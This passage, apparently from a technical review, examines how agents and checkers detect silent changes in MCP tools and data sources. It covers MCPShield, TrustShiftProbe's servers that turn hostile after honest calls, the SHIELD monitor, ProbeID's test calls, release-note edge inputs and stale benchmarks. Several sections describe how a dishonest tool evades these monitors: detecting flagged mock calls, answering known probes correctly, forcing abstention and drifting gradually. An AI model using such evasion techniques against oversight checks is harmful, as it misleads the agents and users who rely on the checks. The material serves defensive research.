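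MCPShield's false-alarm rate varied widely by model, although Zhou and colleagues state that it avoids false alarms. It wrongly flagged 2.35% of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini and 29.41% with Qwen3-235B, and the average across the models was about 12%. If 10 of 1,000 servers were malicious, a monitor with that average rate that caught nine of them would also flag about 115 harmless ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested MCPShield on servers that users run on their own machines. A client usually cannot see which files a remote server opens, because the server's owner controls the computer it runs on. Each mock call also carries a flag that marks it as one, so a malicious server that can read the flag could behave well only for those calls. Zhou and colleagues leave remote servers and attackers who adapt to the system for future work. They also tested only attacks, so it is unclear whether MCPShield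 would detect an honest change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, which involves no forbidden file or address.

TrustShiftProbe is closer to that case because its servers change the results and leave the definitions alone. If r is the correct result of call number t, the server returns

r when t < N, and A(r) when t ≥ N,

where N is the call at which it turns hostile and A is the alteration. The benchmark has 360 tasks, which cover nine kinds of attack in finance, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In sessions where the agent received an altered result, the attack succeeded 69.5% of the time.

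They attribute this to the trust that the honest calls build. But they report no comparison with servers that are hostile from the first call, so the experiment does not show that agents became more trusting. The agents may accept plausible results whenever they appear, as they did in the earlier tests of altered values.

The team's defense, SHIELD, uses the early calls in a session to learn what normal results look like, then checks later results for missing fields, unusual numbers of records, and values far outside the earlier range. A language model can also judge whether a result is plausible, but the main findings rely on the simpler checks. SHIELD lowered the overall success rate of attacks from 69.5% to 42.7%. The table shows three of the attacks that altered the content of a result.

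| Alteration | Attack success without SHIELD | Attack success with SHIELD |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning reversed, such as "in stock" to "out of stock" | 87.9% | 38.3% |
| Values changed gradually | 77.1% | 40.5% |
| Real data returned for the wrong item | 90.6% | 74.0% |

The last kind is the hardest to catch because the data are real and consistent. SHIELD also did poorly on code repositories, where it lowered the success rate only from 70.0% to 64.7%. Rostamzadeh and colleagues think the large and varied results there make the baseline less precise.

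A monitor on the weather tool's readings can miss a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit if past readings vary widely. Suppose it flags any reading more than three interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, where the interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of past readings. For one city in July, the quartiles might be 24 and 29 °C, so the limit is 29 + 3 × 5 = 44. After the switch, a 27 °C day appears as 81 and raises an alarm. If the agent asks about cities all over the world, the quartiles might be 5 and 25 °C, so the limit is 25 + 3 × 20 = 85 and the same reading passes.

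SHIELD wrongly flagged 7.7% of honest calls. If these errors were independent, about 70% of honest sessions with 15 calls would have at least one false flag (1 − 0.923¹⁵). In practice the errors probably cluster in certain tasks, but an agent that makes many calls would still be interrupted often.

SHIELD builds its baseline from the current session, so if a tool switched to Fahrenheit last week, SHIELD would treat the Fahrenheit readings as normal. A monitor for semantic drift therefore needs records from earlier sessions, preferably from when someone last confirmed what the tool does. Even then, an attacker can change the results gradually enough that no single step triggers an alarm, a limit that Rostamzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment also tested only tasks that retrieve information, not tools that send payments or delete files, where one missed change could do lasting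 harm.

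## Can test calls reveal a change that the description hides?

A test call can reveal a change in a tool even if its owner has left the description, schema and version number alone. Suppose a unit converter turned 5 miles into 8.05 kilometers when someone approved it, but now returns 9.26 kilometers. It now treats "mile" as a nautical mile, and comparing its old and new descriptions would not show this. A probe is a test call whose response a checker compares with a recorded one. It requires no access to the tool's code, so it also works on remote servers, where hashes and pins miss silent changes. But a probe can reveal a change only on the inputs someone tries, and a different response may contain new data rather than a new meaning.

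### How ProbeID works

ProbeID, the system that Chen and colleagues built, turns this idea into a routine check.

1. When someone approves a tool, ProbeID generates up to 512 valid calls from the input schema, including extreme values and listed options. It stores these calls with the tool's responses in a bank.
2. Before the agent uses the tool, ProbeID secretly draws m calls from the bank and sends them to whatever now runs under the tool's name. If several tools share the description, it sends the same calls to each candidate.
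3. It removes fields that normally vary, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest of each response in a standard form.
4. It scores how far each response is from the stored one, from 0 (the same) to 1 (completely different), and averages the m scores. By default the score is roughly the share of fields that differ.
5. It accepts the candidate with the lowest average if that average is below a threshold and clearly lower than the next candidate's. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the decision to a person or another program. A single candidate only has to meet the threshold.

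The check is reliable only if the stored responses are correct. If a tool was already faulty when someone approved it, ProbeID will accept the fault and may reject the correction.

ProbeID can miss a change because it deletes variable fields before comparing responses. It deletes twelve fields by name, including `date`, `id` and `created_at`, so it would miss a tool's `date` field switching from local time to Universal Time. In one of the team's tests, 40 altered tools looked identical to the genuine ones only because every change was in a deleted field.

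### How many probes are needed

Suppose that the genuine tool is among the candidates and that the scores for different probes are independent. The candidate closest to the stored responses is then the right one with probability at least 1 − δ if

m > (2/γ²) log(2(n + k)/δ).

- m is the number of probes sent to each candidate.
- n is the number of tools in the registry and k is the number of imitations added to it, so n + k is the largest possible number of candidates.
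- δ is the probability of a wrong choice that the user will tolerate.
- γ is the margin, the smallest gap between the genuine tool's average distance and that of any wrong candidate, taken over all the probes that ProbeID might draw.
- log is the natural logarithm.

The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of m independent scores between 0 and 1 differs from its true value by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2mε²). The right tool has the lowest average as long as every candidate's average is within γ/2 of its true value. With n + k candidates, the probability that at least one average is off by γ/2 or more is at most 2(n + k)e^(−mγ²/2). Requiring this to be less than δ gives the bound.

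For nine candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is log 360, or about 5.886. A margin of 0.5 requires 48 probes (8 × 5.886 = 47.1, rounded up), and a margin of 0.1 requires 1,178 (200 × 5.886 = 1,177.2, rounded up). At a margin of 0.5, doubling the number of candidates to 18 raises the requirement only from 48 probes to 53, because the number of candidates is inside the logarithm. The margin matters much more, since halving it quadruples the number of probes.

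The bound allows for noisy responses, so it is cautious for a tool that always gives the same response to the same call. For such a tool, a single different response proves that something has changed. If a change affects a share φ of the inputs, the probability that m independent probes all miss it is

(1 − φ)^m.

If a change affects one input in twenty, 32 probes will all miss it with probability 0.95³², or about 19%. Reducing that probability below 5% takes 59 probes.

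Chen and colleagues checked this formula on two real programs that write data as JSON, one from Python and one from a JavaScript engine. The two produce the same output for most inputs, but Python writes 62.0 where JavaScript writes 62, and they treat accented letters differently. When about 15% of the possible probes contained such values, 16 probes distinguished the programs in 93 of 100 trials, which matches the formula.

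The 19% figure applies only if one different response is enough to raise an alarm. ProbeID's basic rule for a single tool is more lenient and allows an average distance of up to √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) above the tool's normal variation. For 32 probes this allowance is 0.24, so even if every difference counts as a distance of 1, at least 8 of the 32 responses must differ to raise an alarm. A change affecting one input in twenty alters between one and two responses on average, so it will nearly always pass undetected.

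A larger sample can still miss changes. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the team sent all 512 stored calls to 22 tools running on their own machine. Changes affecting one input in twenty went undetected on 14 of them. A stricter rule, added after the team had seen these results, caught those changes, but it also rejected every harmless update that altered a response, such as one that added a field.

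### Accuracy and the comparison with exact equality

In each of 450 test cases, ProbeID had to pick the one genuine tool out of nine with the same description. The tools' responses came from real services, but the team had altered values or removed a field in the responses of the other eight. With up to 12 probes per tool, ProbeID picked the right one in 95.6% of cases. Methods that read only the descriptions were right 11% of the time, the same as guessing. In the 4.4% of cases that ProbeID missed, at least one altered tool gave the same responses as the genuine one to every available probe.

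This was an easy test. On a similar set of cases with four altered tools, a check of only each response's type and length scored 92.7%, against 95.2% for ProbeID. The 95.6% also comes from a version that could not abstain. With thresholds based on the theory, ProbeID decided only 15% of the cases, all correctly, and abstained on the rest. With nine candidates and 12 probes, those thresholds require a gap of 0.99 between the two closest candidates, so ProbeID can decide only when their responses to nearly every probe are completely different.

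A simpler check is to test whether each response, after the same cleaning, exactly equals the stored one. The table shows results for this check, ProbeID's distance, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistic that compares the two sets of responses as wholes. Each case had four altered tools.

| Condition | ProbeID's distance | Exact equality | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random variation | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
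| Ten varying fields that the cleaning step does not recognize | 95.0% | 8.3% | 95.1% |
| Each value varies with probability 0.2 | 92.7% | 64.1% | 94.9% |

Exact equality fails when a tool's responses vary, because even the genuine tool no longer matches its own record. When responses are stable, though, exact equality needs far fewer probes than ProbeID's distance. Suppose a response has five fields and a change alters one of them on every call. ProbeID's distance is then 0.2, while exact equality counts the whole response as different and gives 1. By the bound for nine candidates, ProbeID's distance requires 295 probes and exact equality requires 12.

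The team measured this difference on eight tools, including unit converters and a medical calculator, that someone could have replaced with an altered version under the same name. The table shows how often each check accepted the altered version, averaged over 1,000 random samples per tool.

| Probes | Accepted by exact equality | Accepted by ProbeID's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.4% | 80.7% |
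| 32 | 0.6% | 75.0% |
| 64 | 0% | 55.2% |
| 128 | 0% | 13.5% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% |

Neither check rejected a genuine tool in this experiment. A developer could therefore call each tool several times when approving it, then check for exact equality if the responses are all the same and use a graded measure if they vary.

### Changes that no probe reached

Two more altered tools passed both checks at every sample size but still returned wrong values to a working agent. One calculates the determinant of a matrix, which it looks up by a name that an earlier call must create. ProbeID's generator supplied names that did not exist, so the genuine and altered tools returned the same error.

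The other tool, `convert_batch`, converts a list of measurements in one call. Its input is a nested list of requests, and the generator could produce only seven different probes for it. None included a type of conversion that the alteration affected. The margin γ was 0 for both tools, so the bound gives no guarantee, however large m is.

Test calls can also miss a change that affects only a small part of a response. When the team requested 40 records at once from a tool that had altered a single field in one of them, the distance was 0.002. ProbeID's distance still ranked the tools correctly, but the gap between them was too small for it to accept either. Exact equality would count the whole response as different, which is another reason to prefer it for stable tools.

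A developer can check what a bank of test calls returns before relying on it. If most of the responses are errors, the bank tests little besides the error messages. Chen and colleagues found that ten of 35 tools with stable responses on public servers returned an error to every probe.

### Attackers who adapt to the probes

A dishonest owner can make a tool respond correctly to some inputs and wrongly to the rest. If the correct responses cover a share ρ of the possible probes, a random sample of m probes misses the deception with probability ρ^m, which is about 19% for ρ = 0.9 and m = 16. If the owner knows a fixed set of probes in advance, they can make the tool respond correctly to exactly those, and the test will miss the deception every time. ProbeID's sample therefore has to stay secret, at least until the owner has chosen how the tool will behave.

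In 14,080 trials with such partly honest imitations, ProbeID never selected one. But the genuine tool was also among the candidates, at a distance of 0, so an imitation could at best tie with it and make ProbeID abstain. When an owner replaces the genuine tool, it is no longer a candidate, so ProbeID accepts the altered version whenever that version responds correctly to every sampled probe.

The team also had a language model write imitations of 50 tools. With eight imitations per tool, ProbeID identified the genuine one in 84% of cases when the model knew nothing about the check. When the model knew how ProbeID works, ProbeID identified the genuine tool in 10% of cases and abstained in the other 90%. An attacker who cannot get an imitation accepted may still be able to keep agents from using the real tool by causing ProbeID to abstain.

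Repeated checks also weaken the test, because each one sends part of the bank of test calls to the server. The server's owner can store these calls and eventually learn to answer them all correctly. A new bank would help, but creating it would require a trusted copy of the tool to supply the answers.

### New data and new meaning

Chen and colleagues recorded responses from 59 read-only tools on 16 public servers, then repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks to see what changes in ordinary use. They counted a tool as changed only if its responses differed more than they had between calls made in quick succession at the start. Seven of the 59 tools changed, although the recorded version of every server stayed the same.

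| Tools | What changed | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation | Its recommendations, gradually, until the distance reached 1.00 on day 55 | The documentation service behind the tool, though the team did not identify what had changed there |
| Two file tools and one demonstration tool | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation that brought in a different release of a supporting library |

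The error messages changed because the version pins covered the servers but not all their dependencies. The servers accept a wide range of releases of the supporting library, and the installer chose one from that range. Pinning the main package therefore did not keep the tool's output constant.

None of the seven is a confirmed change of meaning. The weather tools worked as before, and their readings still meant the same thing. The share of tools whose responses changed, 12%, is therefore a poor estimate of how often semantic drift occurs. A checker that treats every difference as drift would reject a working weather tool every day.

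The opposite mistake, accepting a changed tool, is also possible. The team later applied ProbeID's basic rule to the last repetition, using exact equality and up to 32 probes per tool, and the rule accepted four of the seven changed tools. Three of these had only one stored call each. The allowance for one call is 1.36, more than the largest possible distance, so the rule could not have rejected them.

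Probes whose correct answers never change can distinguish a change in meaning from a change in data. A unit converter should always convert 5 miles to 8.05 kilometers, and a weather archive should always return the same temperature for a given day in 2020, unless its owner corrects the record.

If a tool offers only live data, a checker can send the same query to a second source at the same time. Suppose `get_weather` returned 24 for Chicago when someone approved the tool and returns 84 today, while another service reports 29 °C. The stored 24 doesn't help because the weather has changed since. But 29 °C is 84.2 °F, and if the tool also returns 50 for a city that the other service reports at 10 °C, a switch to Fahrenheit would explain both readings. The second service must not have changed its own units, and it should not get its data from the tool being checked.

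The documentation recommender has no correct answer to store, so someone would have to read and judge its new suggestions. In MCPShield, Zhou and colleagues have a language model make such judgments and instruct it that changes alone are not malicious. The model gives a high score only if the behavior conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects. A switch to Fahrenheit would not conflict with "Get current weather information for a location", which doesn't mention a unit.

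### Choosing inputs from release notes

Random probes work best when a change affects many inputs. If the owner has published a release note, a tester can instead test the behavior it describes. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps when a language model repairs a program after a software update. They built 73 tasks around 60 documented changes in Python, JavaScript (as run by Node.js) and the database program SQLite. Seven of the tasks were controls in which nothing relevant had changed.

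Many of the changes were silent. One is in Python's `sum()`, which adds decimal numbers more accurately in version 3.12 than before. Adding 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999 in the old version and 1.0 in the new one. A company's stored totals from the old version may therefore not match recalculated ones, although totals of whole-number amounts are the same in both versions.

Each task worked as follows.

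1. The researchers started with an old program that met a stated requirement on the old software.
2. They wrote a set of code fragments from which a model could assemble a repaired program, and ran every possible combination on the new software.
3. They decided which repairs were correct with hidden tests that no model saw.
4. They then applied a release check, which ran each repair on a few visible inputs and tested whether the output met the requirement. The old program, running on the old software, supplied the expected outputs.

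When the release check used only typical inputs, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. The researchers then added one edge input per task, such as the ten additions of 0.1, which they wrote from the release note to trigger the documented change. With these inputs, 6.5% of the wrong repairs passed, and the check still blocked 1.0% of the correct ones. On 15 changes that the researchers added after first seeing this effect, the share of wrong repairs that passed fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

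The 41.0% depends on which wrong repairs the researchers included, so it is not a general error rate. When they expanded the set from 405 fragments to 1,491, 27.8% of the wrong repairs passed with typical inputs, and the edge input cut this to 4.5%. Many of the added fragments were so obviously wrong that any input exposed them.

The researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden tests, which could have biased the results in favor of the edge inputs. A language model that audited the 73 tasks also objected to part of the definition of correctness in 34 of them. Excluding the disputed tasks did not weaken the effect, and the results for model-written inputs partly reduce the concern about authorship.

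### Test inputs written by models

GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote up to three extra inputs per task. It received the release note, the requirement and a typical example, but not the program or the hidden tests. The other models wrote their own inputs before repairing the programs. The table shows how many of the wrong repairs from the first set of fragments passed when each group of inputs was added to the typical ones.

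| Added inputs | Wrong repairs that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| One edge input from the researchers | 6.5% |
| Up to three from GPT-5.6-luna | 7.0% |
| The same, minus inputs that the model marked as exempt from the old result | 15.7% |
| Written by qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 10.0% |
| Written by gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% |
| Written by Qwen3-8B | 24.0% |

Three of GPT-5.6-luna's inputs happened to match hidden ones, and without them its figure is 9.0%. The fourth row shows the effect of a safeguard meant to keep the check from requiring something impossible. The researchers had asked the model to mark any input for which the repaired program no longer had to reproduce the old output. The model often marked the inputs that revealed the change, so the safeguard removed them.

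The models' own tests also helped less when the models made the repairs. In 456 attempts, Qwen3-8B made 98 wrong repairs that passed the tests on typical inputs. Its own tests, with the same safeguard, reduced this to 80, and the researchers' edge input reduced it to 24. The benefit of a model's own tests was not statistically significant for any model.

The data give little support for the idea that models miss their own mistakes and that a different model should therefore write the tests. On the 21 tasks for which every model had written tests, 16.1% of wrong repairs passed tests written by the model that made them, and 18.7% passed tests written by another model. GPT-5.6-luna's test inputs worked best whichever model had made the repair, so the test writer's ability may matter more than whether it also made the repair. The comparison covers four models, and the researchers planned it only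 after seeing the results.

### Harder wrong repairs and free-form programs

The researchers then made the task harder by adding 233 fragments that gave the old output on typical inputs and were mostly wrong elsewhere. As intended, 99.0% of the resulting wrong repairs passed on typical inputs. On the edge input, 31 of the 297 wrong repairs still passed, and the pass rate averaged across tasks was 16.8%.

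A single edge input checks only one point in the range of inputs that a change affects. For example, Python now refuses by default to convert text with more than 4,300 digits into a whole number. Suppose a program must handle longer numbers, and the edge input has 5,000 digits. A repair that uses a workaround only above 4,500 digits would pass this test but fail at 4,400 digits, which a test with 4,301 digits would reveal.

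Testing more inputs from the affected range therefore helps. Of the same 297 repairs, 24 passed GPT-5.6-luna's inputs, but only 10 passed both those inputs and the researchers' edge input. These cases may also be rarer in practice than in the experiment. Across all four models, wrong repairs that used the harder fragments passed the edge input only three times.

Assembling a program from prepared fragments is an artificial task, so the researchers also had three models write whole programs. The table covers wrong programs that ran without an error on the typical input.

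| Model | Wrong programs | Passed typical inputs | Passed with the edge input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 65 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The edge input was much less effective against GPT-5.6-luna's mistakes. The model had also read the release note, so it may have handled the documented case correctly and gone wrong elsewhere. But its 23 wrong programs concern only nine of the software changes, and the drop from 71.3% to 48.1% is not statistically significant. GPT-5.6-luna also made few mistakes, and the edge input lowered the share of all its attempts that ended in an accepted wrong program from 8.2% to 5.8%.

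The results suggest that the mistakes stronger models still make may be in areas that release notes don't cover. The researchers did not test any flagship model as a programmer or test writer.

### A test must reach the changed behavior

A probe, whether one of ProbeID's random calls or an edge input, reveals a change only if the old and new versions respond differently to it. The checker must also keep the part of the response that differs. The determinant probes failed because they named matrices that did not exist, and whole-number amounts cannot expose the change to `sum()`. A reading of −40 would not reveal `get_weather`'s switch to Fahrenheit, because −40 °C and −40 °F are the same temperature.

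A set of 32 random test calls has about a 0.3% chance of detecting a change that affects one input in 10,000, while a single well-chosen edge input will detect it every time. Random calls work better when nobody knows what has changed, since an edge input that reveals one change usually won't reveal another.

An edge input may have to be very specific to reveal a change. In GitHub's server, for example, the default for new repositories changed from public to private. A test that sets the visibility gives the same result on both releases. Only a call that omits it reveals the difference, so a generator that fills in every field would miss it.

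Test calls are harder to time for remote tools. ProbeID records its answers before anyone knows what will change. Chen, Zhu and colleagues wrote their inputs after reading the release note, and could still run the old software to get the expected outputs. Users of a remote tool cannot run the old version once its owner replaces it. They can work out the expected result from the release note, if it is precise enough, or ask the owner to keep the old version available for a while. *Accepted but Wrong* did not test remote services, so its figures may not hold for them.

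A developer can prepare by storing the source's answers to inputs that the agent's own rules depend on. If a skill warns of ice when the temperature is below 0, useful probes include readings just above and below freezing. For the sports desk, they would include a known paying subscriber whose identity nobody has checked. Ordinary accounts of public figures would not reveal the change, because the old and new meanings of "verified" agree for them.

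### Side effects

A probe executes the tool, so testing a payment tool may move money. Calling the sports desk's publishing tool to see whether it still saves drafts could publish a test article. ProbeID's survey of public servers therefore included only tools that read information.

Chen and colleagues used a sandbox, a separate copy that they could reset, to test tools that store or change data. One was a counter that adds 1 at each call. When all the calls went to the same running copy, the totals kept rising, so even the genuine tool did not match its own record and ProbeID abstained in all 30 trials. When each round of probes started from a fresh copy, ProbeID distinguished the genuine counter from one that adds 2.

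In a sandbox, ProbeID could also test what a tool writes. In one small database, a new value should replace the old one, but an altered version ignored the second write. ProbeID detected this by writing a value, overwriting it and reading the result. A probe that only wrote values would have missed the change, because the original and altered versions returned the same confirmation.

Users usually cannot reset a remote server, so they depend on its owner for a test account or a mode that performs no real action. The tool may behave differently there than in normal use. Some effects also never appear in a response. For example, ProbeID would accept a mail tool that began sending copies of messages to another address while still returning the usual confirmation.

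### The cost of repeated calls

ProbeID sends each probe to every candidate, so the number of calls grows quickly. In the example with nine candidates, the 48 probes require 432 calls, and the 1,178 require 10,602. The team ran each call twice to measure normal variation, so recording the banks for 77 tools on four servers took 76,174 calls, about 990 per tool.

How long the test calls take depends on the tool. Checking all 512 calls took 0.66 seconds for tools on the team's own machine, but only 96 calls took about 4.2 minutes for tools that query a public weather service. Services may also charge for each call or limit how many a user can make.

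Most checks can stop earlier. A sequential version of ProbeID examines the results after each group of probes and decides as soon as the evidence is strong enough. When every answer from a local tool had changed, it rejected the tool after eight probes on average, while an unchanged tool took 128. A monitor such as SHIELD avoids the extra calls by examining the results the agent already receives, but it cannot choose inputs that would expose a change.

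Harmless updates also create work. In the team's tests, ProbeID rejected all 16 tools whose error messages had been reworded. Someone then has to compare the old and new responses, decide whether the meaning is the same, and record a new bank.

### Undocumented changes

An edge input written from a release note can only test a change that the note mentions, and many notes are incomplete. *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases* (Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann, 2026) compared the code of Python audio packages with their release notes. The notes named only 8.9% of the modules (files that other programs import) that were removed. After checking a sample of the matches by hand, the researchers lowered this estimate to 4.3%. They also cite a study by Du and Ma, in which the change lists for 45 Python packages omitted 114 of 405 incompatible changes (28%).

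These studies count changes to code structure or programming interfaces, so they do not show how often owners fail to document silent changes in behavior. Such changes may be harder to document, because the owner has to notice them first. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 97 studies, found that existing methods detect interface changes accurately but cover few changes in behavior. Updates whose version numbers indicate compatibility also regularly break other programs. Some of those programs depend on behavior that the owner never intended, so the owner has little reason to announce a change to it.

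Documentation and tests can each catch changes that the other misses. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) reports that regression tests, which rerun old checks on new code, could not detect 19% of the documented incompatible changes in a sample of JavaScript packages. Sometimes developers had written no test for the behavior, or their tests were too general. Other times the behavior appeared only under outside conditions, such as a network error. The backoff function that switched from seconds to milliseconds would also be hard to test, because a program uses it only after a request has failed.

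## Why can a fixed benchmark miss a change in the meaning of its inputs?

Probes and edge inputs test a source, but developers usually decide whether an agent is ready for use by scoring the agent itself on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. Most benchmarks use static evaluation, in which the tasks, sources and correct answers all date from one time. An agent can therefore keep a high score long after the sources it uses in practice have changed meaning.

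A fixed benchmark can miss a change in meaning for three reasons. It may hold old copies of the sources, so the agent never sees the change during the test. The answer key may be old, so answers based on the old meaning are marked correct. Or the score may depend only on whether the agent completed the task, so wrong values along the way don't lower it. A developer who updates the sources still has to check the answer key and the scoring.

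### What the score leaves out

Suppose that a share q of an agent's tasks at work touch a source that has changed. The agent succeeds on a share a of the unaffected tasks and a share b of the affected ones. Its success rate at work is

S = (1 − q)a + qb.

A static benchmark contains no tasks affected by the change in meaning, so it estimates only a, the agent's success rate on unaffected tasks. In deployment, a share q of tasks is affected, and the agent's success rate on those is b. With a = 0.90, b = 0.40 and q = 0.12, the overall success rate in deployment is 0.88 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.40 = 0.84, while the benchmark score is still 0.90. The gap is q(a − b), here 0.06. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate of a more precise but would not reduce the gap.

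The gap can also change which of two agents is better. Suppose a second agent succeeds on 88% of unaffected tasks and 70% of affected ones. It scores lower than the first agent on the benchmark, but at work it succeeds on about 86% of tasks, compared with 84% for the first. The second agent does better at work whenever q is above 1/16.

The share of tasks with at least one changed source, q, can be much larger than the share of sources that have changed. If a task uses k sources and each has changed with independent probability p, then q = 1 − (1 − p)^k. With five sources per task and a p of 2.5%, q is about 12%. The registry studies do not provide a value for p because they counted edits without checking whether the meaning had changed.

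### Frozen sources

Tool benchmarks began to store responses because live services made their results impossible to reproduce. ToolBench, an early benchmark, sent agents' calls to a large collection of online services. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated some of ToolBench's tests months after its release. The pass rate of ToolLLaMA, a model trained to use tools, had fallen from 57.0% to 34.0% with one search method and from 25.0% to 15.0% with another. Only 44.4% of 16,464 calls to the services succeeded.

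That figure overstates how much the services had decayed. About a quarter of all calls failed because the benchmark had processed its own copies of the documentation incorrectly. The language model that graded the answers was also unreliable, and three runs of one method scored between 46.5% and 55.0%. On the other hand, a call counted as successful if its response showed no sign of an error, so calls to a weather service that had switched to Fahrenheit would still count as successful.

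Guo and colleagues replaced the live services with a virtual server, which handles each call as follows.

1. It looks for a stored response to the same call.
2. If there is none, it tries the real service.
3. If the service is unavailable, a language model writes a plausible response, using the original documentation and up to five recorded examples.
4. It stores the new response for later tests.

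With this server, scores barely changed when the researchers disabled half of the working services. But a stored response shows only how the service behaved at the time of the call. An imitated response follows the original documentation, as a reviewer confirmed for 90% of a sample of 50. The server therefore cannot reproduce a change that the service's owner never documented. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *ParaTool* (2026), and *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) extended this approach by training a model on about 110,000 recorded calls to imitate the services.

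Stored responses can also take away the evidence an agent would need to detect a change in meaning. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built 750 test tasks from successful runs on 121 live MCP servers, then tested 24 models on the recorded responses. Any call that was not recorded returns an error. An agent that doubted a temperature could therefore check it with a second weather service only if the original run had also called that service.

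### Frozen answers

Correct answers can become outdated as well. The 2023 question set SelfAware lists China as the answer to "What is the most populated country in the world?", but India has since overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in five widely used question sets. They selected the questions whose answers can change over time, searched the web for current answers, and compared these with the answer keys. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the selected questions had outdated answers, depending on the set.

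The true shares may be lower, because about 10% of the retrieved answers in a checked sample did not match the evidence. The 64% figure is especially doubtful because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where even random answers would disagree with the answer key only about half the time.

Outdated answer keys penalize correct answers. Across eight models, the benchmark marked a current answer as wrong on 8% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. When the source is outdated too, an agent that relies on it is marked correct. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and Jiang and colleagues tested models with and without these passages. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the answer key, but with them it agreed with the key 12.2 points more often than with current facts.

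A benchmark for the sports desk could have the same fault. If it dates from before X began selling badges, its answer key would list publishing as the correct action for a post from a "verified" account. An agent that asked for further proof of identity would lose marks, while one that trusted the badge would get a perfect score.

### Scores that record only completion

Chen and colleagues tested whether a benchmark's score would change when altered tools returned wrong values. They ran 16 tasks from *MCP-Bench* (2025), which gives agents access to 250 tools on 28 servers. The tasks used four servers, including a unit converter and a medical calculator. Each server had a genuine version and an altered one with the same name and tool descriptions. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did the tasks with each version, with and without ProbeID's check.

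The team found the wrong values by repeating the agent's calls on the genuine servers with the same arguments. They ignored fields that vary between calls and counted a call as corrupted if the agent had received a different response.

| Servers | ProbeID's check | Corrupted calls | Tasks with a corrupted call | Task success | Average completion rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Off | 0 of 1,388 | 0 of 16 | 1.000 | 7.75 |
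| Genuine | On | 0 of 1,347 | 0 of 16 | 1.000 | 7.89 |
| Altered | Off | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 1.000 | 7.89 |
| Altered | On | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 1.000 | 7.97 |

The altered servers corrupted only 6% of the calls but affected 15 of the 16 tasks. ProbeID's check reduced this to nine tasks, and the remaining corrupted calls came from the two tools whose changes no probe reached. Task success stayed at 1.000 throughout, even though the check also refused 102 of the agent's calls. If this score were used for both a and b, the formula would show no loss.

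The experiment is small, and the same model served as agent and judge. The team tried a judge from another model family, but it did not keep to the 10-point scale. A corrupted call also does not prove that the final answer was wrong, because the agent may not have used the value. The main result was still the same in all three complete runs, with 15 and 9 affected tasks in each.

Protection on this scale required 126,428 test calls with the altered servers, or about 96 for each call the agent made. A version of the check that used exact equality and at most 32 probes per tool needed 8,412 test calls and left eight tasks affected.

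### The case for frozen tests

An advantage of frozen tests is that two agents tested on different days face the same inputs, so their scores are comparable. A developer can also repeat the test after editing one instruction and attribute a lasting difference in the score to that edit. If the sources had changed in the meantime, the developer could not tell how much of the difference came from the edit.

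To measure how quickly live servers would undermine such comparisons, Kamiński and colleagues repeated the calls from 246 recorded runs. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned exactly the same result and 67% succeeded but returned a different one. Only 0.4% had broken for an identifiable reason, such as a changed schema. Another 320 calls failed without a clear cause. If all of these were lasting faults, the broken share would be 26%.

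Developer tools returned the same result 90% of the time, compared with 19% for science and health servers, so a live test would be less repeatable for some subjects than for others. The overall figure of 67% also depends on the mix of servers, because legal servers, many of them from one publisher, received 46% of the calls. That figure includes new data and reordered search results, so it is not a rate of semantic drift.

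*LiveMCP-101* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that fixed tool definitions and simulated services cannot test agents in settings where results vary over time. Both points are sound. A frozen test measures a well and misleads only when a developer takes a to be the success rate in deployment.

### What other tests vary

Several kinds of test reintroduce change with some control. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) injects faults into recorded responses. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) gives models the same questions every day. A tester can also run the same task with versions of a source from before and after a change.

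| Kind of test | What varies | What stays fixed | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | One tool response | The task and the other recorded responses | b, for the chosen faults |
| Repeated calls to live servers | The date | The calls | How often responses change, which bears on q |
| Daily testing | The date, and perhaps the model behind a name | The questions and answers | Changes in a |
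| Paired sources | The meaning of one source | The task, the agent and the other sources | a and b on the same tasks |

Mazumder and Lia record a normal run, then replay its tool responses with one of them altered. If the agent makes new calls, those go to the live tools, so it can look for more evidence. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. The best agent, based on DeepSeek, handled 105 correctly, and the weakest, based on Llama, handled 77.

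Every agent passed all ten scenarios in which the fields of a response no longer matched the expected schema. They passed an average of only five of the ten scenarios with stale data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the altered response gave the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The response included the year, but three of the five agents still presented the figure as current.

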